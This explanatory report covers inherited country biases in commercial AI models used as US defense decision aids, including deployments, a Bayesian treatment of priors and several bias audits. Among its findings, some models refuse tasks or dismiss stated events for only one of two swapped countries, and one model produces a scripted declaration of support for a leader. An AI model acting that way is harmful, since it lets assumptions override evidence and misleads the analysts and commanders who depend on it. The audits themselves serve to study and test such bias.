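# Inherited geopolitical priors in defense decision aids built on commercial AI models

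## How commercial models reach defense analysts, and what a prior is

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can then answer questions, summarize documents and draft new ones. Since 2025 the US Department of Defense has bought such models from companies that also sell them to the public: Google, OpenAI, xAI and, until a dispute over contract terms in early 2026, Anthropic. Department staff use the models for travel forms, logistics and intelligence work. In intelligence work, a model may sort or summarize incoming reports, or help draft an assessment of what a foreign government will do next. Software that informs a human decision in this way is called a decision aid.

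The companies trained these models for general customers, mostly on text from the web. That text is full of claims about countries: who started which war, whose ministries lie, whose military exercises turned out to be invasions. A model may carry some of this into a threat assessment as a geopolitical prior, meaning what it assumes about a country's intentions, credibility or conduct before it weighs the evidence. Researchers can measure how strong such priors are and how far a buyer's later training changes them. Which stage of training produces them is in dispute. Web text is the obvious source, but the companies train their models further after that stage, and the assumptions could enter then too.

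### From web text to the analyst's screen

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular tasks. Its developer builds it in two main stages, of which pretraining is the first and largest. The developer feeds in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts text slightly better. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the first half of a news story about a border clash, it produces a plausible second half that tends to place blame as similar stories in its training text did. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding what the model should assume about either country. But staff do choose which documents to include, how to filter them and how often to repeat them, and those choices determine which languages,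 newspapers and decades have the most influence.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Staff or contractors write example answers, people or other AI systems grade the model's own answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. At this stage the company does take positions, by setting rules on when to refuse, how to treat contested political questions and how much to hedge. An assumption about a country in the finished assistant could therefore come from the web text, a written policy on political balance, or the graders' preferences. A buyer who can only put questions to the finished assistant cannot directly tell which. Someone who also has the base model can compare the two, but companies such as Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private and seldom offer the base version.

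After this, the model may be trained further for a particular customer. Fine-tuning uses a smaller dataset built for one user or task, such as a few thousand pairs of raw reports and finished summaries. Continued pretraining returns to plain text prediction on a chosen body of documents, such as an agency's archive. Both methods adjust the model's existing weights, so the adapted model can keep tendencies from earlier training. Such a tendency is an inherited disposition, whichever earlier stage it arose in.

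Two further layers shape the model's answers without changing its weights. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before every conversation, such as to answer as an assistant to intelligence analysts, cite report numbers, and use the approved probability terms. In retrieval, software searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the analyst's question, so a model whose training ended months ago can summarize this morning's cables. Retrieval can bias an answer by itself if the search favors some sources, and a system prompt can state a prior outright by telling the model to distrust a given ministry. A buyer can at least read the prompt and the documents.

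| Stage | What it changes | Who controls it | What the buyer can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Weights, using mostly web text | Developer | The finished model's answers, and a general description of the data at most |
| Post-training | Weights, using written and graded answers | Developer | The answers, and any behavior policy that the developer publishes |
| Fine-tuning or continued pretraining (optional) | Weights, using a smaller chosen dataset | Developer, contractor or buyer | Everything, if the buyer runs it; otherwise whatever the contract grants |
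| System prompt | Instructions in each conversation | Buyer or contractor, sometimes the developer as well | Its own prompt in full, but not always a vendor's |
| Retrieval | Documents that accompany the question | Buyer or contractor | The document store and, with logging, the passages selected |

### US deployments since July 2025

The first large contracts came on July 14, 2025, when the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The awards were for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself. Staff already had access to models by other routes. The office listed an Army workspace that served the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, and models embedded in several department data platforms, including Advana and the Maven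 Smart System.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, made public through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that included military intelligence and automated decision-making, and those prototypes became the basis of tools that now run on classified networks. Under the contracts, the department could give the companies briefings on missions and threats and test datasets for its own use cases, and the companies would brief the department on how their models performed. The department hoped this would allow "iterative refinement" of the models for work such as intelligence analysis. That phrase could mean retraining a model on defense material or writing better prompts. The public record does not show which, because the government redacted the descriptions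 of the deliverables that it added later.

The most widely used deployment is GenAI.mil, a web platform for the whole department. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reports that it passed one million unique users within two months (the administration renamed the Defense Department by executive order, though a legal change needs Congress). OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would join. Its ChatGPT Mil and a government version of xAI's Grok went live on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three products are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Officials say ChatGPT Mil supports planning, policy, logistics and administrative work. Planning and policy papers contain judgments about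 other countries even when they are unclassified.

Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, is closer to intelligence analysis. According to Breaking Defense (2025), it combines satellite intelligence on possible targets, readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts about unfolding crises in one interface. By then, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces intelligence from imagery, had paid Palantir $28 million to widen access for its own analysts. Much of what Maven does is computer vision. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes software that makes a first pass over images and flags objects of interest, after which human analysts check the labels. Counting vehicles rarely involves judging a government's intentions. The language models that CDAO embedded in the same system could produce such judgments,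 because they work on text and can generate an interpretation of what the vehicles are for.

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defense secretary in July to ask how the department chooses a model for a given purpose and what internal tests it runs to compare the accuracy of models from different providers. She also pointed out that Reflection had not yet released any model to the public. Outside researchers cannot audit an unreleased model, so if analysts come to use one from Reflection, the only evidence about its priors will be what the company and the department collect.

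Anthropic is not on that list. Its Claude models had been part of Palantir's workflows on classified networks, but the department began replacing them after the contract dispute. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors by September 10, 2026, and that all of the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. Those comparisons concern quality and speed, but if the models also start from different assumptions about, say, Iran or Taiwan, the switch changed the assumptions behind the drafts as well, and an analyst working in the same Maven window would have had no particular reason to notice.

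As far as public reporting shows, models on the classified networks read classified documents but are not trained on them, though this may change. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the department was planning secure facilities where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a model would be brought together with the data in an accredited data center. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department meant to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Depending on how the companies did it, this training would count as fine-tuning or as continued pretraining, and surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would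 then shape the model's weights. The copy would still begin as a commercial model, and experiments would be needed to determine whether classified training replaced what the model had learned from web text or only added to it.

### Retrained, or only configured

An audit of a public model's priors applies at least roughly to a defense tool that runs the same model behind a system prompt, with some allowance for the prompt. If someone has changed the weights by retraining, the audit describes the model before retraining, and the tool needs its own tests.

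Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic released in June 2025, is the clearest public case of a customized model. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that the models could run in top secret environments. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists intelligence analysis and threat assessment among the uses. According to the company, the models refuse less often when they handle classified material, understand intelligence and defense documents better, and are more proficient in languages that matter to national security. Refusal habits and language skills mostly come from training, so Anthropic probably changed the weights. The company described the results but not the method or the data.

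The custom GPT, a feature of ChatGPT Mil that lets a user save instructions and attach files, is a clear case of configuration. Ten offices could build ten different assistants with it, all running on the same weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT…* that user data stays inside the ChatGPT Mil environment and does not go into training. This is sensible security practice, but it also means that the underlying model does not learn from users' corrections. An analyst who fixes a slanted assumption about a country in one draft should expect to find it again in the next.

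For most of the other tools, the public descriptions are too vague to show whether the model's weights were changed. The Department of War calls ChatGPT Mil "tailored to warfighter needs" and, in the same sentence, "a familiar commercial experience". In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez mentions the department's "special version of Gemini" without explaining what is special about it. DefenseScoop, the trade publication that carried Vincent's reports, has used the phrase "military-tuned". Any of these descriptions could refer to new weights, or equally to a commercial model running on approved servers with a military system prompt. The same uncertainty applies to the ChatGPT and Grok models now in Maven.

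One contract document suggests that the department has wanted changes in how a model behaves, as well as in where it runs. The document, published in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", although OpenAI and the Pentagon both maintain that the signed contract has no such clause. A developer would normally meet such a request with more training. The document concerns refusals rather than assumptions about countries, but training aimed at one behavior can shift others, so a low-refusal version would need its own check.

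### A prior in numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a starting assumption and new evidence ought to combine. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a hypothesis is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 30% chance means odds of 30/70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio measures the weight of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Intelligence analysts have had this formula for decades. *Theorem for Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, explains it and compares its results with the guesses of college students who watched someone draw poker chips. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* deals with strategic warning,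 the effort to spot an attack before it comes. Its competing hypotheses are imminent attack and no imminent attack, and Zlotnick proposed testing the method by replaying old crises with only the evidence available before anyone knew the outcome.

Suppose two language models are used to estimate whether a brigade's move toward a border is hostile. Before any further evidence, the first model puts the chance at 30% and the second at 50%. Both then receive a report that field hospitals have appeared behind the brigade. Such a report is twice as likely if the move is hostile as if it is an exercise. The first model's odds rise from 0.43 to 0.86, or a 46% chance, and the second's rise from 1 to 2, or a 67% chance. Both models have updated correctly, but their estimates are still about as far apart as they were before the report.

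In a written product those figures turn into words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and governs analysis across the US intelligence agencies. An analyst who expresses a likelihood must take the term from one of two parallel lists:

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
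| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

On this scale the first model's 46% is a "roughly even chance" and the second model's 67% is "likely". A commander who reads that an attack is likely may well act differently from one who reads that the chances are about even, yet the two estimates differ only because the models started from different probabilities. The bands also make small differences look larger than they are. Had the first model started at 29% instead of 30%, it would have finished just under 45%, which the scale calls "unlikely".

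A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage of them used the Directive 203 framework, because analysts use "likely" and "unlikely" as ordinary words. Language models also learned these words from ordinary usage, so a model's "likely" may not mean 55 to 80%, perhaps even when a system prompt tells it to use the directive's scale.

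More evidence shrinks the effect of a prior, but slowly. After three independent reports as strong as the one about the hospitals, the two models' estimates are 77% and 89%. After five, they are 93% and 97%. Models are easier to compare using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where 0 means no preference either way and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor. On that scale, each report adds about 0.69 to both models' estimates, so the distance between them stays at 0.85 however many reports arrive. In probabilities, the distance matters most when evidence is thin, as it normally is in strategic warning.

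A country's name can also affect the other term of the formula, the likelihood ratio. Suppose a model starts at 50% for each of two countries, and each country's foreign ministry denies any hostile plan. If the model treats one ministry as fairly honest, so that a denial is half as probable when an attack is coming as when it is not, its estimate for that country falls to 33%. If it treats the other ministry's denials as nearly worthless, with a ratio of 0.9, its estimate falls only to 47%. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about credibility. The definition of a geopolitical prior covers both starting odds and assumptions about credibility, since the model brings each to the evidence, but the remedies may differ.

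Bayes' rule can help interpret a language model's answers whether or not the model runs the rule internally. An evaluator gives the model a fixed set of evidence, changes only the names of the countries (the country-swap test), and works back from the answers to the assumptions that would produce them. This works best when the model has to give a probability. When it has to recommend an action instead, a difference between countries could reflect a belief about what each will do or a preference about which should prevail, and the recommendation alone does not distinguish the two.

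### When a difference between countries is an error

States have different records, and a model that gave every country the same starting odds would be wrong about many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of country A's last ten large movements toward a border ended in an attack, and one of country B's last twenty did. Reasonable starting points are then 30% for A and 5% for B. The report about field hospitals raises them to 46% and just under 10%, a "roughly even chance" and "very unlikely". A country-swap test would show a wide gap, correctly. Each starting point is a justified base rate, meaning that it matches how often the event has happened in comparable cases.

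The starting figure becomes a problem when it misstates the record, and there is reason to expect this from a model trained on web text. How often an event appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. People write far more about wars than about exercises that end peacefully, and a country that many people write about in English will have its conduct described more often, and by different people, than other countries will. Records also go out of date, and a model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again, even if the government in question has since fallen. Analysts can check a starting figure against a count of past cases, but they will disagree about which cases are comparable. They have to decide whether to include all troop movements or only unannounced ones, and whether to count from 1945 or from the last change of regime. Two careful analysts can therefore reach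 different base rates for the same country, so a model is clearly in error only when its figure is well outside the range of defensible counts.

A starting estimate that matches the record can still cause errors if the model updates it too little when evidence arrives. Suppose the estimate is 50%, and then trains arrive to carry the brigade home, which is ten times as likely if the movement was an exercise. The odds should drop from 1 to 0.1, a probability of about 9%. A model that answers 40% has treated ten-to-one evidence as if it were three-to-two. Directive 203 sets the same standard for human analysts, who should consider contrary information and be open to changing earlier judgments in light of new developments. A gap that persists between two countries doesn't prove that a model updates too little. The two models in the worked example always stay 0.85 apart in log-odds, yet both respond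 to evidence correctly. A test should therefore measure how far each answer moves when the evidence changes.

The last kind of error lies more with the reader than with the model. ODNI requires analysts to separate intelligence from assumptions, state any assumption an argument depends on, and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. Analysts can't do this for a prior that a model's draft leaves unstated. For example, an analyst who starts at 30% should reach 46% on the evidence of the field hospitals. But instead of the report itself, the analyst sees the conclusion of a model that started at 70% and so reached 82%, or odds of 4.7 to 1. If the analyst treats those odds as the weight of the evidence and applies them to the original 30%, the result is 67%. The analyst has then counted the model's assumption as evidence, which moves the judgment from "roughly even chance" to "likely".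 If the draft had disclosed the model's starting point, the analyst could have divided those starting odds out of the model's conclusion.

Some agencies, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, put a standard notice on products made by a machine. The agency's director, quoted in Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, considers it important that combat commanders, the defense secretary and the president know when a machine produced what they are looking at. The notice warns readers to be careful, but it would also need to give the assumed base rate and its source for them to know what to be careful about.

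## Audits that change the country, the language or the crisis

Most outside audits of released models are variations on the country-swap test, and some also change the language of the prompt. Depending on the audit, the swapped country may receive advice, endorse a policy, launch an attack, or be the one whose version of history the model evaluates. A gap between the results for two countries therefore means something different in each case.

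### Advice to a country in a crisis

The largest audit is the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 scenarios written by postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario has blanks for two actors, and filling them with different countries produced 66,473 questions. The team tested seven models around December 2024 and later added an eighth, DeepSeek-V3. Newer versions have since replaced all eight.

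Every question asks what one of the named countries should do. In one escalation item, Actor A has declared a border treaty void, partly because the area holds natural resources, and Actor B regards the matter as settled. The model must choose, by letter, whether A should accept B's position or quickly move troops into the area to get a better bargain. The benchmark assigns the score to the country being advised, here Actor A. A high escalation score for the United States means that the model often advised the United States to use force, not that it predicted an attack by or on the United States.

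In the two-option escalation items, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. None of the seven models did so for China, Russia or India. The intervention items range from disaster relief to sending troops against a foreign regime, and there too the models usually recommended less intervention to China and Russia. Gemini's rates for Russia and the United Kingdom differed by more than 10%. Every model recommended cooperation to each of the five countries more than 75% of the time, though generally slightly less often to Russia, China and India. The alliance items showed little, since all the models mostly advised every country to balance against a rising power, one of the two options in every item.

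France is not among the five countries that Jensen and colleagues compare, but it appears in CSIS's shorter publications. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that all the models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, the United Kingdom and France than to Russia or China, and CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* repeats this for all eight models. Later publications describe the pattern more cautiously. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from May 2026, attributes it to "some systems", and the abstract of the conference version, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, mentions only "some degree of country-specific biases" in every model. The gap is probably real for several of the models but may not hold for all of them.

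Models also differed from one another regardless of the country. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o chose force in roughly 15% of the two-option items, compared with more than 40% for Gemini, Qwen2 and the small Llama. Gemini and the small Llama, both American, scored about the same as DeepSeek, although CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* presents DeepSeek's high score as a tendency it shares with other Chinese models. With three options, the small Llama chose force far more often than the larger Llama, so a result for one model may not hold even for another in the same family.

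The benchmark doesn't resolve whether differences between opponents contribute to the country gap. Its border treaty item sets the United States against Mexico, China against Russia, and India against Pakistan. Occupying Russian territory carries very different risks from occupying Mexican territory, and a model might reasonably advise more caution about Russia. The team reran its analysis on only the scenarios that all five countries shared, and the results barely changed, so the gap is unlikely to have arisen because some countries faced different kinds of crisis. The opponents still differed in the rerun, and the team leaves the effect of particular pairings to future work.

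Even if the cases were perfectly matched, a gap between them alone would not be enough to identify a prior, because recommendations depend on preferences as well as beliefs. Jensen and colleagues also stress that their questions have no objectively correct answers, so the scores can't be used to determine which country received worse advice. CSIS attributes the country gap to training data, but the benchmark includes no comparison that could test this explanation.

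### Rival accounts of the same event

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models two countries' versions of a historical event and asked which was correct. They collected 109 events from 55 conflicts, mostly from the 18th century to the early 21st, each involving two of four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, the model read a neutral description and two opposing positions. It could choose either position, or answer that both were wrong or equally correct. The basic version did not label which country held which position.

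The table gives the main results for the 14 events between the United States and China. The team asked about each event three times, so each percentage is based on 42 answers, and one answer changes it by 2.4 percentage points.

| Model | Chose US account, no labels | Same, with a request to be unbiased | Chose US account, countries named | "Both wrong", countries named | "Both wrong", names swapped |
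|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81% | 83% | 71% | 7% | 43% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 67% | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 36% | 24% | 0% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 38% | 26% | 76% |

GPT-4o-mini and GigaChat, a Russian model, both strongly preferred the American account. GigaChat chose the American side in 64% of its answers about disputes with the Soviet Union. Qwen and Llama split almost evenly between the two accounts and often answered that both were equally correct. Naming the countries had no consistent effect. It nearly eliminated GigaChat's preference for the American account, and the model mostly answered "equally correct" instead, but it raised GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American side from 76% to 91% in disputes between Britain and the United States.

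In the swapped version, where each account carried the other country's name, three of the four models became much more likely to reject both accounts. A model that responded only to names would have kept choosing the same country, and one that responded only to content would have kept choosing the same text. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models may have been confused, but rejection is also a sensible answer, because a defense of Beijing's policy under an American label is misleading. The models evidently compared the label with the content, so the swap doesn't isolate a preference for a country's name.

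The debiasing prompt added one sentence asking for an unbiased answer free from stereotypes. For GPT-4o-mini, it changed one of 42 answers, in favor of the American account. When a different instruction told the models to answer from the Chinese perspective as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese account in at least 93% of answers. System prompts can therefore have a large effect when they specify a viewpoint. A general request for fairness gives the model no information about which account is closer to the truth, so its small effect is not surprising. A defense office has little reason to trust that such a sentence in its system prompt will remove bias.

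None of these percentages measures accuracy, because the researchers had no answer key. In some disputes, one side's account may be better supported. One country's case may also have been better written than the other's, since the researchers drafted some of the texts with language models (Grok, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini) before editing them.

### Ratings of leaders and the language of the prompt

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, Harvard Misinformation Review, 2025) asked four models directly for their opinions. Between March 3 and 5, 2025, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rated six leaders on four policy areas, from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable). They also rated the United Nations and six countries and territories.

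Home-country favoritism was patchy. All four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy positively and Putin and Trump negatively. All except DeepSeek also rated Xi Jinping below neutral overall. But DeepSeek consistently rated Macron above Xi, and the countries it rated highest were Taiwan and Japan. Mistral, which is French, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok gave Zelenskyy a high score although Elon Musk, whose company built it, was publicly hostile to him.

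DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English, especially in simplified characters, the script of mainland China. Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional characters, and political writing differs between the two scripts, so web text is one plausible source of the difference. Post-training may be another. When the team asked DeepSeek to rate Xi and justify the rating, its reasoning text said that it should avoid commentary on domestic policies, and it then produced a declaration of support for him. This looks like the result of a rule from post-training, although a model's written reasoning does not always reliably show what determined its answer.

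The samples range from 1,200 answers for DeepSeek to 10,000 for Mistral, but they are repeated answers to a short list of questions. They establish that the ratings are stable when the same questions are repeated, not that they would stay the same if the questions were reworded.

A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to analysts. The researchers told GPT-4o and DeepSeek to hold a particular opinion of a leader, then asked how far they agreed with false stories about him. The more favorable the assigned opinion, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Putin rides bears. With hostile falsehoods, the effect was weaker in GPT-4o, and in DeepSeek it disappeared for stories about Xi and Macron. An attitude toward a leader can therefore change how strongly a model agrees with a claim, which is, in Bayesian terms, a change in the likelihood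 ratio. But the researchers assigned the attitude, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's own, milder leanings have the same effect.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes the test as 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the models on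 its own machines, so the result reflects DeepSeek's weights rather than any filter on its public service.

"Four times as many" could describe a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%. CAISI gave rates when it repeated the exercise with more questions, although the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about as high in Chinese. An English-only audit of Kimi would have missed most of the effect, and a desk that works on Chinese documents may well prompt in Chinese.

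CAISI counts only one government's narratives. This is reasonable, since its mandate includes looking for malign foreign influence in adversaries' models, but a low score doesn't show that an American model is neutral, because a model that repeats Washington's claims uncritically could still score low. Not every CAISI evaluation includes the measure. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, hacking, agent security and safeguards but doesn't test for narratives.

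### Endorsers and attackers in newer models

Two audits from the summer of 2026 cover later models and have tighter designs. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) adapted a method from opinion research. Four models scored two mundane policy proposals, a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, from 0 to 100. Only the foreign backer varied in each proposal's text: the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. Each model scored each combination ten times. The models gave only a number in one condition and added a short justification in the other.

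| Model | US | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 → 82.2 | 78.6 → 82.5 | 66.6 → 70.2 | 63.2 → 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 → 72.0 | 72.0 → 72.0 | 54.5 → 53.9 | 56.9 → 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 → 85.0 | 83.0 → 81.2 | 49.9 → 69.2 | 36.2 → 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 → 74.8 | 83.5 → 74.5 | 84.8 → 61.5 | 81.0 → 47.8 |

*Mean score by endorser, averaged over both policies: number only → number with justification.*

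With numbers alone, the three American models gave Chinese and Russian proposals much lower scores than Western ones, by as much as 49 points in Gemini's case. Some of this gap may be warranted. Sharing reports of cyberattacks through a system that Moscow supports carries an obvious risk, and Claude Sonnet mainly penalized that proposal. A Russian endorsement lowered its score for the cyber proposal by about 29 points and for the customs proposal by 1 point. Gemini took 48.5 points off the customs proposal when Russia backed it, which is harder to justify. Chupilkin accepts that trust in a sponsor can affect whether a policy works, but he objects that the model adds this judgment without being asked and doesn't disclose how much weight it has. An unstated prior in a draft assessment raises the same problem.

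Asking for reasons narrowed Gemini's gap and opened one in DeepSeek, whose score for Russian proposals fell by 33 points. An audit that collected only scores would have missed DeepSeek's gap, but an analyst using the model will normally want an explanation too. The experiment tested only two policies, so it can't show how general these effects are.

For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 templates for violations of international law, such as war crimes and acts of aggression, with help from researchers in the field. Each case has two versions, with the attacking country and the victim swapped. The towns have invented names and the events are set in the future. A model must classify the act legally, rate its severity, or argue one side's case. Seven open-weight models, including the 2026 releases Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.7, answered 5,600 pairs of prompts in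 total.

This design removes most of the ambiguity of the CSIS benchmark. A country's past record can justify a different forecast, but here the prompt states what happened, so there is nothing left to forecast. The same blockade should receive the same legal analysis whoever imposes it. (Treaty membership might excuse small differences, since some countries have not joined the International Criminal Court.)

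Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers in each pair on five points: loaded wording, the seriousness of the harm, depth of argument, legal standards, and who bears responsibility. It scored each point from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 15. Because the judge model could itself be biased toward certain countries, the researchers checked its scores by using a second judge model, hiding the country names, and having two people score 50 pairs independently. None of the checks changed the main conclusions.

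The study also has the best controls of any of these audits. Half of the 32 country pairs are rivals or recent enemies, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half are controls, which pair either real countries on good terms, such as France and Germany, or fictional ones. All seven models treated the rivals less evenly than the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. Two points correspond to a moderate difference on one of the five scales or a minor one on two, so the average effect is modest.

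More than half of Qwen's score of 4.96 on rival countries also appeared with countries that were fictional or at peace. Long answers differ for many reasons, and rewording only a prompt's opening sentence also changed them considerably, though swapping the countries added another 1.24 points. Salnikov's test and the CSIS benchmark had no fictional countries for measuring how much of their own gaps was noise.

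For some models, much of the unevenness came from refusing the task, or calling the stated events false, for only one of the two countries. This may be the most important finding for a tool that summarizes incoming reports. If a model rejects a report because the attacker is an unexpected country, its prior has completely overridden the evidence. This would happen precisely when a country acts out of character.

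### Disagreement over which countries benefit

The audits don't produce a consistent ranking of countries. In the endorsement experiment and the leader ratings, the United States and Europe mostly ranked above China and Russia. Two of Salnikov's four models clearly favored American accounts of disputes with China, and the other two were nearly even. The CSIS result is hard to fit into a ranking because frequent advice to use force doesn't obviously favor the United States. The Poli-Bias score rises with unequal treatment regardless of which country benefits, so it can't be used to rank countries.

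DeepSeek's models can look biased in opposite directions. In the CAISI evaluation, they repeated Chinese state narratives far more than American models did, but in the leader ratings, DeepSeek placed Macron above Xi. Chupilkin found no penalty for China when DeepSeek gave only a number, and a penalty of about 13 points relative to the United States when it also gave reasons. Part of the explanation is that these studies used different versions between early 2025 and mid-2026. Chang and colleagues offer another part by distinguishing absolute bias, which compares countries within one model, from relative bias, which compares models on one country. DeepSeek can be more favorable to Beijing than GPT-4o is and still rate Western leaders higher than Chinese ones. Relative bias matters to a buyer who switches vendors, because it shows how the drafts will change, while absolute bias matters to an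 analyst who compares two countries with one tool.

### From public models to defense versions

None of these audits tested Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil or any other government version. The newest OpenAI model they tested through a paid service, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, a year before ChatGPT Mil opened. Abboud and colleagues tested more recent models, but only ones with public weights. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, but they are separate models, and the two Llama models in the CSIS benchmark show that related models can behave differently.

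The test conditions also differed from defense work. The CSIS models answered with a single letter, and the Poli-Bias models had no system prompt and little or no time to reason before answering. A deployed tool writes paragraphs from retrieved documents under a standing instruction. Chupilkin's results suggest that even asking for a justification, a smaller change, can create or shrink a gap between countries.

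If a contractor has retrained the model, an audit of the original is even weaker evidence. Reports on Chinese models differ on how readily developers can remove the original's political positions. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on these models struggled to remove the Chinese Communist Party's official guidance. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model derived from DeepSeek that acknowledged evidence of Uyghur detention camps, where DeepSeek's own model had denied there was any.

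The audits also did not check a model's expectations against what countries went on to do. One way to check would be to replay past crises, as Zlotnick proposed for human analysts, but a language model's training data probably includes how the famous ones ended. Without such a check, a gap between what a model expects of Russia and of France could reflect a justified base rate, exaggerate one, or do both.

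The audits also don't show where the gaps come from, because they tested only finished assistants. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base and finished versions of seven models and traced the bias to post-training.

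## Experiments on where country preferences come from

Two papers from May 2026 disagree about where country preferences come from. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments already affect commercial models through the news text in training data. Bladon and Bent argue that base models are close to neutral about countries and that the preferences arise in post-training.

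The source of a country preference matters to a defense buyer because companies pretrain on overlapping collections of web text, so a preference that comes from pretraining may turn up in every vendor's model. Post-training reflects one company's choices, so the preferences it produces may differ between vendors and change with the next version.

Before 2026, most researchers attributed models' country preferences to pretraining data. Bladon and Bent trace this view partly to Feng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the political slant of a language model's pretraining text predicted how the model behaved on contested topics. Others applied this finding about political leaning to country preferences but did little direct testing.

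### State media in the training text

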